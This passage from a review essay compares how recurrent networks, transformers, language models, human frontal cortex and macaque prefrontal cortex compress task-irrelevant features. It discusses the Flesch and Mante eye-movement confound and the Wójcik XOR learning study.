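Whether motifs have their own units depends on the activation function, as in the modularity study. If activity can't be negative, two patterns can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, because every term in their dot product is zero or positive. Tanh activity can be negative, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be perpendicular while sharing every unit. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters of task periods in tanh networks, but they did not line up with individual units.

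The method is better at finding shared motifs than at ruling them out. A smooth path of fixed points between two cues is good evidence of a shared motif, but if the path breaks, another path between the cues may still be smooth.

### Irrelevant properties in working memory

In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models of working memory*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) tested more directly whether networks keep irrelevant information. Their recurrent networks received pictures of three-dimensional objects through a pre-trained ResNet-50. On each trial, a network compared the current object with the one it had seen one, two or three steps earlier. A cue specified whether to compare location, identity or category.

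Networks trained on a single property generally lost much of the information about the other two. Networks trained on all three kept it, and decoders recovered the irrelevant properties with more than 85% accuracy. This also held at later time steps, so it was not limited to the brief grid-like phase that a gated recurrent network can show at stimulus onset.

The rich blob networks also needed both features across their two tasks, but they still compressed each feature when it was irrelevant. This result may conflict less than it seems to with the findings of Lei and colleagues, who measured decoding accuracy, not distances. A strongly compressed property can still be decodable, so the decoding results are not enough to support their conclusion that the networks maintained a full representation of each object.

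To find out whether tasks share a code, Lei and colleagues trained decoders on activity from one task and tested them on another. The decoders transferred well in simple recurrent networks but poorly in GRUs and LSTMs, which have learned gates that control how much past activity to keep. These gated networks thus combined task-specific codes with irrelevant information, much like the code with separate copies. Poor transfer shows that the codes differ, but it doesn't show that they are perpendicular.

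The study measured angles between the decoding boundaries for object properties, not between tasks. In most models, these boundaries were slightly less orthogonal in the recurrent layer than in the ResNet features it received as input. The difference remained when PCA gave both layers the same number of dimensions. Training for a task therefore doesn't always make feature axes more orthogonal.

Subspaces also separated objects by how long ago they had appeared. As new pictures arrived, the code for an earlier object rotated into a different subspace. The rotation depended on the time elapsed, but was nearly the same for every object.

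### Task vectors for familiar and new tasks

A transformer can often infer a task from examples in its prompt. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied how transformers represent the task they infer. They trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence: rolls of biased dice, input-output pairs from a linear rule, and Markov chains, where each symbol depends only on the previous one. The task was the die, rule or chain that generated the sequence.

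For a given layer, they define the task vector of task k as

θₖ = (average hidden state for task k) − (average over all tasks)

in the limit of a very long sequence. Earlier in the sequence, when the task is still uncertain, the hidden state is approximately

overall average + Σₖ βₖθₖ + a vector for the current token

where the weights βₖ are positive or zero and add up to 1. These weights closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far. For example, suppose one die lands on six half the time and another one time in six, and both are equally likely at first. After two sixes, the probability of the first die is 0.9, so the task part of the hidden state would be about 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂.

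The vectors for familiar tasks sum to zero by definition, so three of them lie in a plane and cannot all be perpendicular to one another. In the Markov-chain model, the angles between them were about 114, 116 and 130 degrees. The near-right angle that Yan and colleagues report is between this plane and the activity for new tasks.

The models trained on sequences drawn 90% from three common tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 rare ones, and were then tested on tasks that had never appeared in training. At the start of training, much of the activity for new tasks lay in the plane of the common tasks, and it largely stayed there when the pool of rare tasks was small. When the pool was large, this overlap fell towards zero as training went on, and the models shifted from choosing among familiar tasks to estimating the new task from the sequence itself.

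The shift depended on how much data each rare task received, not simply on the number of tasks. In Markov-chain models with 32 units per layer, it occurred at about 32 rare tasks, and in those with 512 units, at about 390. But when Yan and colleagues held the amount of data per rare task constant, the models kept choosing among familiar tasks even with 256 rare ones.

Low overlap is weak evidence on its own, because in a layer of 128 units a plane captures on average only 2/128, or 1.6%, of the squared length of a random direction. Yan and colleagues found that the overlap fell to chance level, so the stronger evidence is that it started high and that both subspaces affected the predictions. They subtracted activity in each subspace and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost.

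| Sequences | Plane, common tasks | Plane, new tasks | Other subspace, common tasks | Other subspace, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Linear rules | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

A loss above 100% means that predictions became worse than they would be without context. Subtracting random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of only 2% to 3% on new tasks. Yan and colleagues searched for the second subspace only among directions perpendicular to the plane, so the exact right angle between the two is by design. They found that a subspace restricted in this way still contains almost everything the model needs for new tasks.

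The model's activity has to leave the plane because a six-sided die has five free probabilities and a plane has only two dimensions. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that accurate predictions force the activity away from the plane when new tasks vary along many more dimensions than the plane has. The theorem does not imply a right angle, for which they offer only a tentative explanation.

They also compared familiar word tasks (such as translation and antonyms) with unusual variants (such as giving a word's first letter) in 12 pre-trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters. As examples accumulated, activity for familiar tasks approached the corresponding task vector, while activity for the variants stayed nearly perpendicular to the plane. The main exception was Gemma-3-4B. This part of the study had no interventions, and in layers this large a random direction would also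 be nearly perpendicular to the plane.

### The missing measurement in language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the language-model experiment most similar to the context-dependent task. Llama and Qwen models learned from feedback whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. In some sessions, the model inferred the reversal from one mistake and also changed its answers to the other words.

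In those sessions, a decoder of the current rule transferred better between words (0.85 against 0.75 in the other sessions). Word identity was almost perfectly decodable in both kinds of session, but this isn't evidence for or against compression because the word is always relevant in this task. The study also describes its geometry as orthogonal, but its parallelism score measures only whether the rule shifts activity in the same direction for every word, so a slanted parallelogram would score as highly as a rectangle.

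Zeng and Wang then trained models to make these directions more parallel, without training them to predict the task sequences. The share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16% to 43%. This supports a causal role for the geometry, but the training used labels for the hidden rule, the response and the outcome, so it also gave the models information about the task.

The studies therefore tested different parts of the small-network result:

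| Study | Perpendicular task subspaces | Compression of irrelevant features | Specialised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* | Tested, with mixed results | Not tested | Tested, mainly found with softplus |
| Driscoll and colleagues | Tested through overlap; unrelated tasks mostly separate | Not measured | Tested, found with positive units |
| Lei and colleagues | Tested only whether decoders transfer | Tested through decoding, not distances | Not tested |
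| Yan and colleagues | Tested between familiar and new tasks | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zeng and Wang | Not tested directly | Not tested | Not tested |

There is very little direct evidence on compression in language models. None of these studies compares the distances a feature creates between representations when it is relevant and when it is not. Other work from 2026 comes close but does not make this comparison either. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) added irrelevant text, such as "Springs compress under load", before a question or an unfinished sentence. The models still activated associations of the irrelevant words at those words' positions, so irrelevance did not stop the models from representing them. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that context straightens the path of activity in Gemma-2 for some kinds of task but not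 others, but straightening is a different property from compression. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning narrowed the regions of a few concepts and left most nearly unchanged, but it did not vary which concepts a task required.

A direct test could describe an object to a causal transformer by colour and shape, ask for one of the two, and compare the squared distances in activity that changing each feature produces in every layer. The order of the prompt would matter because activity at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the instruction comes after the description, it can't change activity at the description's tokens, so any compression of the irrelevant feature has to happen at later positions. Even if a layer compressed that feature completely at the last token, later layers could still retrieve it from earlier tokens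 through attention, so it could still affect the answer.

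## Evidence from human and monkey brains

Brain researchers have compared how far apart a feature pushes activity patterns when it is relevant and when it is irrelevant, a comparison that is missing for language models. In people, frontal and parietal regions compressed the irrelevant feature. In monkeys, signals for eye movements could have produced the compression that the same analysis first seemed to show.

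### People judging trees

Flesch and colleagues had 32 people play a gardening game. Each picture showed a tree with one of five leaf densities and one of five branch densities, and participants decided whether to plant it. A blue or orange frame showed which of two gardens they were in. In one garden, leaf density determined whether the tree would grow, and in the other, branch density did. Participants had to learn these rules from the points they won or lost.

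In the main training, participants did 900 trials, one garden at a time. The next day they did 600 trials in a brain scanner, with the gardens mixed and no feedback. Accuracy had risen from 64% before the main training to 88%. Most of the remaining errors did not come from confusing the two features. The line separating the trees that participants accepted from those they rejected was 27 degrees off the correct angle before training and 7 degrees off in the scanner.

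Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. One participant's scans were lost to equipment failure, leaving 31. Flesch and colleagues moved a sphere with a radius of 12 millimetres through each brain, computed an RDM from the voxels inside it, and fitted the grid, orthogonal and parallel models together with the four competing models described earlier. They then repeated the fit in four regions. They located each participant's regions using the other participants' data, so that noise in a participant's own scans could not influence the choice of voxels. The table gives t values for four of the seven models. After correction for seven tests, values above about 2.6 are significant.

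| Region | Orthogonal | Grid | Parallel | Branch density only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 1.76 | 3.46 | −0.75 | 4.74 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 8.18 | 0.60 | −1.31 | 0.19 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 7.77 | 1.31 | −1.41 | −0.35 |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | 7.17 | 1.08 | −1.88 | −0.50 |

In the frontal and parietal regions, only the orthogonal model explained a significant part of the distances. Early visual cortex instead represented the trees similarly in both gardens, with more emphasis on branches than on leaves.

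A transfer test supported this. Flesch and colleagues trained a classifier to tell high from low values of a feature in the garden where it mattered, then tested it in the other garden, where the feature was irrelevant. The classifier succeeded in early visual cortex (t = 8.44) but not reliably in the other three regions. The result for dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (t = 2.32) would have been significant without correction for multiple tests, so that region probably still encodes the irrelevant feature to some extent.

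Fits of the parameterised model also showed compression in both gardens in all three frontal and parietal regions, and no significant rotation between contexts. The compression index also differed from zero in early visual cortex, most strongly when branches were relevant. This could arise without any effect of context, because a region that always responds more to branches will seem to compress leaves whenever branches are the relevant feature.

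Participants with more orthogonal activity also tended to confuse the two rules less. Flesch and colleagues measured how closely each person's choices followed the two correct boundaries and correlated this with how well the orthogonal model fit their brain activity. Kendall's tau was 0.27 in posterior parietal cortex, 0.36 in mid-cingulate cortex and 0.38 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A tau of 0.38 means that in about 69% of all pairs of participants, the one with the more orthogonal activity also followed the boundaries more closely. The correlation is moderate and does not show that the geometry caused the behaviour, since people who paid more attention in the scanner could have scored higher on both measures.

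### More components in frontal cortex than in visual cortex

One result seems to contradict the structured account. Flesch and colleagues needed 9 principal components to explain 95% of the variance in early visual cortex, but 15 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 19 in each of the other two regions. In their simulations, networks with orthogonal geometry needed fewer components than those with a grid.

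They responded by removing components, smallest first, and refitting the models. Two components were enough for a reliable fit to the orthogonal model in each frontal and parietal region, and keeping more than six did not measurably improve it. They concluded that the task structure occupies a small subspace of the activity.

Noise could explain the extra components, since a region with a weaker signal needs more of them to reach 95%. But the removal test cannot show that the remaining components are only noise. The orthogonal model has three dimensions, so its fit would not improve even if the other components held real information, such as interactions between leaves and branches. The test shows that the orthogonal structure lies among the largest components, but it does not determine the total dimensionality of the frontal code.

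### The monkey recordings and their reanalysis

fMRI measures neural activity only indirectly, and each voxel pools a very large number of neurons. Flesch and colleagues therefore also analysed recordings that Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, had made from two macaques, A and F. The monkeys watched a cloud of coloured moving dots. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps to control eye movements, and comprised 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons.

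Mante and colleagues had expected the irrelevant feature to be filtered out before it reached this area. They used regression to find separate axes for motion, colour and the monkey's choice, and found that irrelevant inputs were only slightly weaker than relevant ones. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further along the motion axis than moderate relevant motion did, but it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. They proposed that the same circuit receives both features and selects between them while accumulating evidence for a choice. An earlier reanalysis, *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020), also found that prefrontal activity encoded both relevant and irrelevant information.

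The 2022 reanalysis by Flesch and colleagues supported the opposite conclusion. They sorted the trials into 72 conditions (six motion strengths, six colour strengths and two contexts) and averaged the activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In monkey A, the orthogonal model fitted best, and a classifier could reliably decode only the relevant feature. In monkey F, a model with a single feature fitted best. Flesch and colleagues attributed the difference from the original report to timing, because the activity was more grid-like earlier in the trial, as in their recurrent model.

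In their reanalysis, Flesch and colleagues originally described monkey F's neurons as barely sensitive to motion, whereas Mante and colleagues had found that colour was the weakly represented feature. The results differed because Flesch and colleagues had switched the labels "colour" and "motion" in two main figures and two supplementary ones. They corrected the error in December 2022 and did not withdraw the claim of compression.

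### How eye movements can imitate compression

Members of both teams challenged that claim in a short joint note, *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that motion, unlike colour, was tied to the eye movement the monkeys used to answer.

In the motion context, the monkey had to look at the target on the side the dots moved towards, so rightward motion led to a rightward eye movement on every correct trial. In the colour context, the monkey had to look at the target that matched the dots' colour. The red and green targets swapped sides at random, so red dots led to leftward and rightward eye movements equally often.

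Many neurons in the frontal eye field respond strongly to the coming eye movement, and this was the largest signal that Mante and colleagues found. In the motion context, the average of all trials with rightward motion also contains the signal for looking right, so the difference between rightward and leftward motion includes the difference between the two eye movements. In the colour context, each direction of motion goes with both eye movements equally often, so their signals cancel in the average. The distance between the averages for rightward and leftward motion is therefore larger when motion is relevant, even if the neurons represent the motion itself equally strongly in both contexts.

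A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose motion and colour each move the activity between −1 and +1 on their own axis in both contexts, with no compression at all. The eye movement moves it between −2 and +2 on a third axis. For averages over correct trials, the squared distances are:

| Context | Only motion differs | Only colour differs |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 4 + 16 = 20 | 4 |
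| Colour | 4 | 4 |

In the motion context, colour seems to have shrunk to about 45% of the length of motion. If the contexts are one unit apart, adding the eye-movement signal raises the correlation between the squared distances and those of the orthogonal model from 0.24 to 0.50. The averaged log ratio of irrelevant to relevant distances is misleading here because it is −0.8 even though nothing has been compressed. The effect is confined to one context, which can be seen only by examining each context separately.

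Flesch and colleagues classified about 65% of the responsive units in monkey A as selective for a feature only when it was relevant, and reported a strong bias towards the colour task. With the corrected labels, the bias would be towards motion, as an eye-movement signal predicts.

Simulations for the joint note with uncompressed inputs reproduced the RDM results that Flesch and colleagues had taken as evidence for compression. Both teams concluded that the monkey data are consistent with largely uncompressed inputs. They also noted that the two original analyses had defined colour differently. Flesch and colleagues used the colour itself, red or green, while Mante and colleagues used the side of the target that the colour indicated. Mante and colleagues had also made their motion and colour axes perpendicular to the choice axis, which kept eye-movement signals out of them.

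This problem doesn't affect the human data because the buttons for "plant" and "don't plant" swapped sides at random. A leafy tree led to a left press as often as a right one, so signals for the finger movement cancelled in both gardens. A signal for the decision itself would still have followed the relevant feature, but it would have put "plant" on the same axis in both gardens. That is the parallel geometry, and the parallel model explained nothing significant in any of the four regions.

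### What later analyses of the same recordings add

The joint note did not settle how the monkeys ignore the irrelevant feature. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to the recordings. Context changed only the interactions within the circuit in one, and only the inputs, slightly, in the other. The models explained the activity equally well, and both reproduced the paths along the motion, colour and choice axes on which Mante and colleagues had based their argument. A small change in the inputs could therefore be enough for the monkeys to ignore the irrelevant feature, because the circuit amplifies that change over time.

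Langdon and Engel fitted their eight-node circuit to the same recordings and found that context did suppress the irrelevant feature, in both monkeys and for both features. They checked that correlations with the choice did not explain this. When they removed the connections between the nodes, the axes they found showed much less suppression, as in earlier regression analyses. Suppression was also weaker on trials where the two features pointed to different answers and the monkey chose wrongly, which suggests that suppression matters for behaviour.

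This does not re-establish the 2022 result. The subspace that Langdon and Engel identified held only 11% of the total variance in monkey A and 7% in monkey F, so a feature's representation can shrink there while the feature still causes large distances in the activity of the whole population. No one manipulated these neurons, so the evidence linking them to behaviour comes from the errors, and it is weaker than the evidence from the stimulation experiments Langdon and Engel could run on their artificial network.

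### Prefrontal cortex while a rule is being learned

All these recordings came from subjects who already knew the task. In a study published in June 2026, Wójcik and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques as they learned a new rule, starting with their first session. On each trial, the monkeys saw blue or green, then a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward, which is an XOR rule. The shapes were also either wide or narrow, but their width never affected the reward.

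The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. As they learned, they looked away early more often on trials that would bring no reward, which showed that they had learned the rule. Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons and divided the sessions into four stages. They moved the electrodes before every session to record new cells, so the results describe changes in the population rather than in individual neurons.

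| Measure | From stage 1 to stage 4 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding of colour | Fell | 0.029 |
| Decoding of shape | Fell | < 0.001 |
| Decoding of width | Fell | 0.032 |
| Decoding of XOR | No significant change | 0.813 |
| Shattering dimensionality (mean over 35 dichotomies) | Fell | 0.01 |
| Variance on the first principal component | Rose from 47% to 58% | < 0.05 |

To test whether the mixing was random, they measured each neuron's sensitivity to colour, shape and XOR just before the outcome. They compared the spread of these sensitivities with the spreads in the random and minimal populations they had constructed. In stage 1, the recorded neurons were indistinguishable from the random population (p = 0.316). By stage 4, they differed from it (p < 0.001) and had become more like the minimal population, in which neurons respond only to XOR.

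Failing to find a difference from randomness is weaker evidence than finding one, especially because measurement noise can make any set of sensitivities look like a round cloud. Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, because colour, shape and XOR were all decodable in stage 1. Short recordings are also unlikely to explain the later decline. They can make even random recurrent networks look low-dimensional, but trials were the same length throughout.

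Reward is a more serious problem because XOR and the coming reward were the same variable in this experiment, so a growing signal for expected reward could look like a better code for the rule. Wójcik and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment that added two colours, pink and khaki. One worked like the original blue and the other like the original green. They analysed the activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward would come.

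At that point, the only useful information is which of the two rules applies. Decoding of this context stayed stable over learning, while the difference between old and new colours became harder to decode (p < 0.001), as did the interaction between the two variables (p = 0.023). This time the neurons mainly distinguished old from new colours in stage 1, rather than starting out random. Wójcik and colleagues interpret this as a response to novelty. The neurons resembled the random population in stage 2 and then moved towards the minimal one.

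The code for context also began to generalise. In stage 1, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not reliably predict its preference between the matching new colours (r = −0.15, not significant). By stage 4, the correlation was 0.37. A decoder trained on one pair of colours also became more accurate on the other (p = 0.023), and by the end it was about as accurate as one trained and tested on the same pair. For shape, the correlation across colour pairs rose from 0.15 to 0.48. The code for XOR transferred from the start, possibly because the shapes were already familiar.

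Wójcik and colleagues found a similar shift towards the minimal code in older recordings from four other monkeys, made before and after the monkeys learned to report whether two shapes matched. Expected reward cannot explain this result, because both answers could earn a reward in that task.

Brains may discard information they can already ignore in order to save energy. Wójcik and colleagues trained networks of 400 units with and without a penalty on overall activity. Only the penalised networks learned the minimal code, while the others kept their random mixture. The networks received XOR as a ready-made input, so the simulation shows which variables they keep rather than how they compute the rule. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* (2025) extends the idea to recurrent networks, where noise strength and the penalty on activity together determine the geometry.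 It also finds that prefrontal activity moves towards a minimal code during learning.

### How far the findings can be reconciled

Wójcik and colleagues propose that earlier studies disagreed about prefrontal cortex partly because they recorded from it after different kinds of training. A random mixture of features is useful while an animal does not yet know which combination matters, and a compact code is enough once it does. Many earlier experiments taught monkeys a task in pieces, or switched between blocks in which different features mattered, which could have led neurons to keep encoding all the features. In the XOR experiments, the monkeys met the whole task in the first session, and one feature, width, was never relevant.

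This fits the dot task, in which the relevant feature alternated between colour and motion. It fits the human results less well, because relevance also alternated between leaves and branches, yet frontal cortex compressed the irrelevant one. The length of training does not resolve this either. Monkey A performed more than 160,000 trials over the recording sessions, while the human participants had about 1,200 trials of practice and testing before scanning.

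| | Tree task | Dot task | XOR task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects analysed | 31 people | 2 macaques | 2 macaques |
| Signal | fMRI | Electrodes | Electrodes |
| Main area | Frontal and parietal cortex | In and around the frontal eye field | Lateral prefrontal cortex |
| Response | Button, side randomised | Eye movement, tied to motion | None required |
| Useless information | Leaves or branches, in turn | Colour or motion, in turn | Width always; colour and shape once combined |
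| When measured | After training | After training | From the first session |

Useless information faded in both the tree and XOR studies, but the resulting geometries differed. People kept leaves and branches on separate axes, while the monkeys in the XOR task came to represent mainly the combination that predicted the reward, which is closer to the parallel geometry. The tasks may explain the difference, since the monkeys had no further use for colour and shape once they had combined them, and the random button positions gave people little reason to put both gardens' answers on one axis. Flesch and colleagues suggest that with fixed buttons a parallel code might appear further downstream, for example in premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Nobody has yet tested this by scanning people on the tree task with fixed buttons, or by recording from monkeys on the dot task with motion and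 eye movements unlinked.
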